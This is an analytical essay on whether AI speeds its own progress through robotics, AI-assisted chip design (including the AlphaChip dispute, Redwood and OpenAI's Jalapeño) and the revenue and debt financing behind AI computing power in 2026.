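Results across several tasks varied much more. Later in November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages. Their main difficulty was grasping objects. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

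The models did worse on longer jobs. In Robots' Last Exam, another simulated test from the same month, nine models tried 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* reports that none finished any job when controlling a realistic robot body. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks when each began from a prepared starting point. Planning was therefore only part of the problem. The robot body also limited what the model could do, and errors built up over a long job.

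These scores can mislead in either direction. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first despite struggling with precise movements, because many tasks rewarded general knowledge. With a few more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first. The Mercedes-Benz result suggests that general-purpose models may also do worse than systems trained for one robot.

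Better control software can also help a lot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. After the experimenters changed the control software but not the model, successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the typical time fell from nearly 17 minutes to four.

In the same experiment, a robot controlled by a leading general-purpose model cost far more than the worker it would replace. Each of the improved attempts used about $13 of AI processing, or roughly $190 per hour of robot work. Binder's figures imply about 50 cents of computing per hour of human work replaced, several hundred times less, and his pessimistic case raises this only tenfold. In the discussion of his first post, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could strongly slow growth, but expected costs to fall before long. Specialized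 models should also be much cheaper to run, and Google DeepMind (2026) has one small enough to run on the robot itself.

Robotics experts interviewed for Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) also pointed to wear, repairs and safety around people. The article concludes that solving all these problems will take many years, perhaps decades. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* reported in June that most humanoids on show were remote-controlled or limited to particular chores.

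An estimate of decades may be too pessimistic, since AI is improving quickly and helping with the work. But Binder's claim that physical skill will follow from mental skill needs more support, because language models were proving famous conjectures in the same month that they failed to load a dishwasher. Current models can't do every remote job either, so the claim hasn't been properly tested.

### More factories and more chips

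A fast-growing industrial base would supply nearly everything needed to make and run chips, including buildings, power, chemicals, metals, cooling equipment and data centres, but it is less certain to supply the most advanced chips at the same pace. A commenter on Binder's first post argued that the newest chips would plausibly be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy can make up for long delays by investing more in chips.

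His reply works once fast growth is under way. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders have to start factories today for an economy eight times as large. That's expensive but possible when chips are a small share of output. Building ahead doesn't help in the first three years, when the only factories available are those started before the boom. Money also can't easily replace the experience of the few companies that make the most precise machines. Binder concedes in his fourth part that robots and chips could prove more limiting than energy.

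The accounts are too coarse to settle the dispute. They list detailed inputs for about 400 industries, but have data on capital needs for only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives each industry its group's average, so a chip factory is assumed to need the same capital per dollar of sales as electronics manufacturing in general. Chip factories are exceptionally expensive, so this probably understates how hard they are to copy. The tables also describe American production in 2017, while the most advanced chips and the machines that print them come mainly from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Binder acknowledged that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

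More factories wouldn't make each chip better, because that improvement depends on the chip technology loop. They also wouldn't remove manufacturing time. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, spends about 90 days in production. Binder assumes that AI could cut this to about 30 days.

If chip output doubled every year along with everything else, AI computing power would grow more slowly than it has recently, when it doubled every seven months. But the recent pace probably depends partly on switching existing factories to AI chips, which can't go on forever. Automated industry could keep the number of chips growing after that. One doubling a year would still be less than a third of the recent pace for effective compute.

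## Tests and industrial use of AI in chip design

The chip technology loop makes each chip better, rather than adding factories to make more of them. Parts of this loop already exist. Google, Nvidia and OpenAI use AI to help design the chips that run AI, and in 2026 a startup used AI for nearly all the work of turning a specification into a chip design. The gains so far are small compared with the ordinary progress of chips, and engineers have argued for years over whether the best-known gain, from Google's AlphaChip, is real.

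### From specification to finished chip

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do and how much power it may use. Engineers then choose an architecture, meaning the number and type of computing units, the memory and the connections between them. They write the logic as code, in a language such as Verilog, and run simulations and proofs to check that it meets the specification. Software turns the code into a list of circuit components and connections. Engineers then use software to place the components and route the wires between them. After final checks the company sends the design to a factory, a step called tapeout. The first chips come back some months later for testing.

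| Stage | Who does the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| specification and architecture | people, with AI comparing some options |
| logic code | people with AI help; AI alone in a few prototypes |
| verification | people with AI help; AI alone in a few prototypes |
| placement and routing | conventional software and AI, towards goals that engineers set |
| manufacture | factory staff and machines, with AI in some calculations and inspections |
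| first tests and low-level software | people, with AI writing some of the code |

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes how the commercial tools have changed. In the early 2020s Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading sellers of chip-design software, added AI that searched for better layouts for designs people had already finished. Newer agents write logic code, run the other design programs, read the results and try again. By 2024 Cadence and Synopsys had announced hundreds of chip designs completed with their AI tools. Those counts are good evidence of wide use, but they don't measure how much better the chips were or how much sooner they were finished.

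### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip works on floorplanning, a part of the placement stage. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block contains up to a few hundred large components, called macros, and a huge number of tiny logic gates. A good layout keeps wires short, delivers signals on time and avoids crowding.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated this as a game. A neural network places the macros on a grid, one at a time. A conventional program then spreads clusters of gates around them, and the network receives a score:

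score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how crowded the components are. Both weights, λ and γ, were 0.01. The network is then adjusted so that moves leading to high scores become more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Every move before the last earns zero, so training takes many attempts to identify which moves helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this inefficiency among AlphaChip's weaknesses.

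The score is only a quick estimate of a layout's quality, because the network has to try thousands of layouts and commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate each one properly.

Unlike other methods, this one had the network practice before working on a new block. The network trained for 48 hours on 20 other blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), then spent up to six hours on the new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues found that training on more blocks led to better layouts.

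Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts for five TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, an academic program. In all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in either of the others. Compared with the engineers' layouts, AlphaChip's had a greater total delay across all late signals on three blocks, but used less wire on three and less power on three, with power ranging from 12 percent lower to 2 percent higher. The researchers called the layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones, which is a little generous for timing but otherwise fair. Their larger claim was that AlphaChip could do in hours what took engineers months.

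### The dispute over AlphaChip

Igor Markov, a specialist in placement software, wrote in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the paper left out most of what a reader would need to check it. He objected that Google never released the TPU blocks, that outsiders didn't know how skilled the human designers were or how long they had worked, and that the six hours excluded the practice runs. He also argued that Google had used RePlAce in a way its developers had not intended. Two earlier studies, one by a second team at Google and one at the University of California, San Diego, had found that an old technique called simulated annealing produced better layouts. The technique starts from any layout and makes random moves and swaps, accepting some bad ones at first so that it doesn't get stuck.

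In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that neither study had tested their method properly. They said an independent committee at Google had found that the internal study's data did not support its conclusions. They wrote that the San Diego researchers had skipped the practice stage, and compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. According to the paper, the San Diego researchers also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, stopped training too early, and tested on designs for older manufacturing technology.

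Markov drew attention to fraud allegations that a former Google researcher had made in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and say the researcher told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of it. *Nature* investigated the paper, then published an addendum in September 2024 and removed a note warning readers about the paper's claims. Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. The senior San Diego researcher, Andrew Kahng, helped write RePlAce. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company.

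The best evidence comes from *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed study that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues completed in late 2025. It was much larger than their first San Diego study (2023). This time they started from the network that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks. They trained it for twice the suggested number of rounds, with ten times as many experience collectors as before, and used designs for a 7-nanometre process. They then finished each layout with commercial software and measured the result.

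Simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. The paper reports that AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in six of the nine, though the table of results seems to show five. Human experts beat AlphaChip on most final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor in a 12-nanometre process, show how the methods differ. Lower is better in every column.

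| Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 1) | Power (AlphaChip = 1) | Total delay, in clock cycles | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with Google's training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43 | 51 |
| simulated annealing | 0.87 | 0.98 | 46 | 9 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.66 | 0.95 | 139 | 0.3 |
| human experts | 0.71 | 0.95 | 15 | under 12 |

The commercial placer took about 20 minutes and saved a third of the wire, but left more signals late. People did best overall.

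Goldie and colleagues had complained that comparing a 2020 method with later commercial software was unfair. Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer on one design, and its layout still used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's. They also found that AlphaChip's score was a poor predictor of results in the finished chip. Among good layouts, the score's rank correlation was about 0.4 with final wire length and below 0.1 with signal timing. In addition, one run could produce a usable layout while an identical run on the same machine produced nothing.

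This answers most but not all of the objections. Google recommends first training the network on blocks similar to those a company wants to place, and Cheng and colleagues had no TPU blocks. When they trained their own network on variants of a public design, it did worse than Google's. Some of their training runs on more varied data failed altogether, and they don't know how much more computing would have helped.

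A fair comparison would test the best current version of each method on the same blocks, run by people who know how to use it. It would count practice time (or spread it over all the blocks that benefit), repeat each run, and judge layouts after routing instead of by AlphaChip's own score. Google could come close by letting an outside group run the test on old TPU blocks. Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published Markov's article, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and didn't get them.

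### What Google reports from its own chips

According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 of the v5p (September 2021) and 25 of Trillium (October 2022). It also supplied seven layouts for Axion, Google's general-purpose processor. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that its layouts used less wire than those of Google's human experts, by 3.2 percent for the v5e and 6.2 percent for Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that MediaTek, a large chip designer, has extended the method for its own products. Google has published little about AlphaChip since, although its *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* still describes AlphaChip as part of how the company designs its next chips.

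Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. It is hard to believe that Google would do this with a product worth billions of dollars, and Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after they scored better than the experts' work. The growing use is therefore decent evidence that AlphaChip was at least as good as what Google's team would otherwise have done, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-run commercial placer. Goldie and colleagues report a blind test from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties each time, but software licences forbid them to publish the details.

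The dispute matters less for the feedback loop than its intensity suggests. Even if all of Google's figures are right, using 6 percent less wire in 25 blocks makes a chip slightly better, but not 6 percent faster.

### Language models and agents

Writing chip logic is harder to grade than placing blocks, because a circuit can pass a thousand tests and still fail in a rare case. Nvidia researchers' *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) has 783 tasks from experienced hardware engineers, such as writing logic, fixing faults and building tests. The best models of mid-2025 solved no more than 34 percent of the code-writing tasks on the first attempt. That was low compared with their results on ordinary programming, probably in part because far less chip code is public.

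Models have improved greatly at programming in the year and a half since then, so the score is now a historical baseline. Newer tests are closer to real jobs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists HWE-Bench, in which agents repair real hardware bugs, and FIXME, which tests the whole verification process. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on agents that design hardware and software together, cites a similar benchmark for complete systems on a chip.

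Finished designs may be more informative than scores. *CHIA* also cites two 2026 papers by the company Verkor. In one, an agent designs a 1.5-gigahertz processor that can run Linux. In the other, an updated agent takes 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. Five weeks after starting with empty code repositories, the project had a tapeout on a community shuttle, a shared production run that carries many people's small designs. The agents had also proved properties of each layer of the system, from the application down to the circuit.

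That would once have taken an expert team years, so the agents save a great deal of labour. But a small design on a shuttle doesn't have to compete with Nvidia's chips on speed or power consumption. The agents have shown that they can produce working circuits cheaply, but not that they can produce better circuits than the best human teams.

### Redwood

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, reports in *Redwood* (2026) that two human architects wrote a specification for an AI accelerator and an AI system did everything below that level, including the logic code, tests, formal proofs and low-level software. The work took less than two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, a new version was running in under 48 hours, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*.

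So far, Redwood exists only as a prototype on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for prototypes but much slower than a chip made for one design. On a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the prototype produced 12.1 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano board.

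Architect Labs projects that Redwood would reach 49 tokens a second on 1.3 watts if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process. That would be 1.75 times the speed of the Nvidia board, which uses 2.6 watts, and 3.4 times its work per watt. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, stresses that this advantage is a projection.

The projected speed seems to come from multiplying 12.1 by the ratio of the Nvidia board's clock speed (1,020 megahertz) to the FPGA's (250 megahertz), which gives 49.4. This would assume that the finished chip runs at about the same clock speed as Nvidia's and does proportionally more work. That is plausible for the circuits, but memory may not keep up, and the power figure is harder to check until somebody makes the chip. Peddie's description of the project in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* as "a prototype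 and a projection" is about right.

Architect Labs also ran the small language model on Redwood, and its design system used the model to find several improvements to Redwood's own operations. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, but the model was one component of a larger system, and the work has not produced an improved chip. Architect Labs says it is preparing a version for TSMC to make.

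The measured achievement is the design time, which was two weeks to a working FPGA prototype. That is very fast, and it would matter even if the final chip only matched Nvidia's.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is better evidence because it has been built and runs large models. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom for inference (running finished models). It isn't designed for training new ones (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026), so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that.

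OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that its Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three public models. The benchmark comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose staff OpenAI invited to its laboratory to test the chip, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026). The power figures are the chips' official ratings, not measurements of whole data centres. When only Nvidia's system used a technique for predicting several tokens at once, Jalapeño's advantage on one model fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, which is still large for a company's first chip.

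Most of Jalapeño's advantage over the Nvidia systems probably has little to do with the use of AI in its design. The chip does only inference, uses newer memory and keeps data close to the circuits that need it, and people chose that architecture. OpenAI's direct comparisons with human work are narrower. Tom's Hardware reports that AI improved one type of multiplier circuit by 56 percent, another arithmetic block by 21 percent and a third by 10 percent. AI also made the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models, 10 percent smaller.

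A 10 percent saving in area leaves room for about 11 percent more matrix units. Memory speed limits part of the work, so the whole chip's performance probably improved by less than that, unless the new circuits also saved a lot of power. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the complete chip with and without AI's changes, which would measure the actual gain.

OpenAI also says that AI-written code for selected operations ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This is the largest AI contribution it reports, but as a software gain it belongs mostly to the direct loop.

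The claim about Jalapeño's design time has weakened as more details have emerged. OpenAI (2026) first announced that the chip had gone "from design to production in nine months". In August the company said the nine months ran from initial design to tapeout. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers OpenAI's conference talk, reports that the nine months began with the first logic code and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Shan and colleagues get about 16 months by counting from the first hires in mid-2024.

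According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, a custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design from scratch. The 16 months is the fair figure to compare with that range, and it gives a saving of two to eight months. Part of this saving comes from Broadcom's reuse of large amounts of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

### AlphaEvolve, Ricursive and the design companies

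A smaller example from Google fits the definition of the loop more closely. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and test code, had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. Gemini runs on TPUs, so an AI model had improved the kind of chip it runs on. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ordinary design software had found the same saving at a later stage, so the practical gain may have been close to zero.

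Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to turn the feedback loop into a business by developing AI that designs chips. Within months it raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Infobae reports that the company optimizes a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks, and that Goldie talks of designing a chip in a week. The company has not announced any production dates or new contracts with manufacturers.

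Even complete success by Ricursive would cover only part of chip design, because the company takes over once the specification, architecture, logic code and verification are finished, according to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The established companies are working on those earlier stages too. In February 2026 Cadence launched an agent for chip design and verification, and Siemens launched a set of agents for verification. Nvidia trains models on its own designs and documents, which no outside supplier can get.

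If the agents work as advertised, their main effect may be that more companies can afford to design chips. Goldie argues that companies have to be very selective about which chips they design when each design takes a year or two. Cheaper design would allow specialized chips for many more purposes, including particular types of AI model. Specialization may bring larger gains than better layouts do, which is consistent with Jalapeño's results.

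### Lithography and yield

Manufacturers also use AI, though they publish much less about it. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, but the features are so small that the light blurs them. Computers therefore have to calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print as the intended one, which takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2024 Nvidia and TSMC reported that moving this work from ordinary processors to Nvidia's chips made it 40 to 60 times as fast, and that generative AI then doubled the speed.

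Most of that gain came from faster hardware, which creates a separate feedback in which AI chips speed up the calculations needed to make AI chips. This shortens one step in preparing for production but doesn't speed up the printing of wafers. It can also improve quality by making more elaborate mask patterns practical.

AI also helps factories raise their yield, the share of chips that work. Machine-learning systems sort images of defects and search records from hundreds of process steps for the cause of a fault. Yield matters a great deal for the feedback loop because raising it increases the supply of chips without waiting for a new design. If yield rises from 60 to 66 percent, a factory produces 10 percent more working chips from the same wafers, a gain as large as many of the circuit improvements offer. But chipmakers guard their yield figures closely, so it is unclear how much of any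 rise is due to AI.

### How long one pass takes

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best publicly documented case of a full design cycle that used AI. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates its tapeout to November 2025, and OpenAI plans to start installing the chips by the end of 2026. The lengths of time below are approximate.

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| first hires to first logic code | mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 |
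| first logic code to tapeout | early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 |
| tapeout to first models running | November 2025 to early 2026 | 3 |
| testing, software and production | early 2026 to end of 2026 | 10 |

The total to first deployment is about 29 months, and shipping in large numbers takes longer. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists the steps required after tapeout: validating the chip, raising the factory's yield, building the chip into complete systems and developing the software further. Google was slower still with Trillium, which taped out in October 2022 but wasn't announced until May 2024.

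If AI saved all of the two to eight months, it shortened Jalapeño's cycle by 6 to 22 percent. If Ricursive or a competitor cut the nine months from logic code to tapeout to one week, the cycle would still take about 20 months, and the loop would run only 1.4 times as fast. If the whole design process, from the first idea to tapeout, took no time, the cycle would take 13 months and the loop would run 2.2 times as fast.

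To go beyond that, AI has to speed up manufacturing and the work after tapeout. The software work looks promising. OpenAI says AI helped its engineers bring three unfamiliar models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. Manufacturing is harder to speed up because a wafer passes through hundreds of physical steps in sequence. If existing factories are full, building a new one adds further delay.

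Companies don't wait for one cycle to finish before they start another. OpenAI says its second-generation chip is deep in development and its third is taking shape. Google's three TPU tapeouts with AlphaChip were about 13 months apart. Customers can therefore get a better chip every year even though each takes more than two years. Overlap doesn't shorten the feedback, though. Jalapeño couldn't help to run the AI that designed its successor until it was installed, and by then much of the successor was finished. (The gap between the TPU tapeouts also stayed the same while AlphaChip's share of the blocks rose, although floorplanning is too small a part of the work for this to mean much.)

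### How large the gain is

Chips were improving quickly long before AI helped to design them. The GATE simulation starts from an improvement of about 28 percent a year, or about 80 percent over a 29-month cycle. A single generation can improve by more. Google's TPU 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, announced a year earlier, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. However, a newer chip may also be larger and cost more.

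An 11 percent gain from AI-designed circuits equals about five months of progress at the trend rate of 28 percent a year. AlphaChip's 6 percent saving in wire would equal three months if all of it turned into performance, which it surely doesn't. After AI makes a matrix unit 10 percent smaller, similar gains will follow each year only if AI keeps getting better at the job or finds new parts of the chip to improve.

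To measure the loop, researchers would also need evidence that the better chip led to better chip design, and nobody has that yet. Jalapeño isn't in service, Redwood hasn't been manufactured, and AlphaChip's contribution to the TPUs is too small for anyone to trace its effect on Gemini's quality and, through Gemini, on later chip design. The strongest evidence is for a more modest claim, that AI saves engineers time at several stages of design and finds improvements of around 10 percent in some circuits.

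The growth models in which chip research is the most powerful place to automate warrant caution for another reason. Their high estimates of the returns to that research come from the history of transistor density, which rose mainly because manufacturers learned to make smaller transistors through research on light sources, materials and chemical processes. Nearly all the AI successes described here are in design. An AI that designs a chip in a week still has to use the transistors that TSMC can print, so even if AI automated most of chip design, humans could have to do most of the manufacturing research that raised density.

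## Spending data: how AI revenue and investment turn into computing power

AI's contribution to chip design is still hard to measure, but company accounts show that AI helps pay for chips through the investment loop. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than covered the cost of the computing power it was using, while OpenAI still relied on investors to pay for much of its computing power.

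### From better models to revenue

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got bigger, which is very unusual. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, suggest that coding agents may be the cause, since they became useful for much more work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had sped up growth in a similar way. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023, and its growth then slowed to threefold.

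In both cases, revenue jumped when models gained a new ability, as the feedback loop requires. But according to You and Bye, growth from late adopters should continue for a while even if models stop improving.

A newer model doesn't guarantee more revenue. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 then got a lukewarm reception, and that annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. OpenAI had also cut prices, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, so customers may have used its models more without paying more.

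Two months is a short time, and some customers may have chosen Anthropic instead of OpenAI. The two companies' combined sales are a better guide to the industry. They rose from about $18 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third, a rate equivalent to 4.7-fold growth in a year. Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share, but this barely affects the growth rate because both companies grew by about half. Fourth-quarter figures will show whether the whole market slowed or only OpenAI did.

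### Who pays for the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing power and earned about $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Investors therefore had to cover a third of the computing bill and everything else the company spent. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned $33.2 billion and spent about $18.8 billion on computing. The computing figure is calculated from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which reports that computing expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from the same months of 2025. Anthropic's computing bill fell from $1.51 to 57 cents per dollar of revenue.

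The bill was still rising fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its spending, so each dollar of computing brought in about 2.7 times as much revenue as in 2025. Better models probably account for much of that increase, though Anthropic may also have moved machines from research to serving customers.

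The two companies were in very different positions in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| cash and similar assets | $132 billion | over $130 billion |

Anthropic's $567 million loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. It plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but its revenue for the year will probably be about $35 billion (quarterly sales of roughly $6,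 $7, $10 and $12 billion).

Customer revenue may pay for the machines Anthropic uses now, but both Anthropic and OpenAI are ordering future machines based on expectations. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year, roughly equal to a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's commitments run to the end of the decade and average more than $180 billion a year, over three and a half times its current annual revenue. Some of these commitments are less binding than they sound. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

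Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build a large share of the world's AI data centres, and until recently they could pay for them from their older businesses in advertising, online shopping and software. Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

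Their income isn't keeping up with that spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts and found that capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and cash from operations about 23 percent. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter. Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All five companies are still profitable, but they increasingly need outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

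### Borrowing before the revenue arrives

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that paid for it. Of this debt, about $34.5 billion was for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion was for five data centres to house them.

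For the chips, the deal works like this:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
2. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then makes up what the lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

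The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that gap, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. In a similar arrangement for the data centres, Google backs the rent owed by Fluidstack, which will lease the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

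Borrowing shortens the loop's time lag by letting a company order machines before it has the revenue to pay for them, so that it doesn't have to wait for revenue and then again for delivery. Anthropic had already arranged much of the financing by the time its annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. The bet paid off, but a company that orders on a forecast has to pay for the machines even if demand falls short.

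Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for the leading companies. That seems right for Anthropic, whose revenue grew fivefold in a few months, but it is less convincing for OpenAI. The study also came out in August, before AI shares fell in the autumn.

### Circular financing and the autumn sell-off

Broadcom and Google are suppliers that help their customer buy from them, and critics call such arrangements circular. If suppliers' money comes back to them as orders, their sales make demand for AI look stronger than it is. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*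 (2026). When Anthropic went public in November, six suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of its shares.

In Anthropic's case, the amounts are too small to support the strongest version of this complaint. Amazon's investment could cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and the six suppliers' $26 billion is about 3 percent of Anthropic's total commitments. By comparison, customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in a single quarter.

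The guarantees are more worrying than the share purchases, because Broadcom would have to pay out just as it lost a major customer, and probably when there was little demand for second-hand TPUs. OpenAI is also a more serious case, because it loses money and because large suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia depend on its orders.

Investors became much more nervous in October and November. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* quotes the analyst Kyle Rodda, who attributed the whole sell-off to fears that disappointing AI revenue would lead companies to invest less, which would reverse the investment loop. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology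 companies fell 6.4 percent.

AI companies continued to raise money despite the sell-off. Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever and raised $107.3 billion, including the suppliers' purchases (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its round to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. At that price, Anthropic's proceeds would cover about 2.8 gigawatts, while the $10 billion cut from OpenAI's round would have paid for about a quarter of a gigawatt. So far the sell-off has changed which company can afford more machines, with little visible effect on how many the industry buys.

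### How fast computing power is growing

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but sales of new chips show recent changes sooner. Measured by computing power, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

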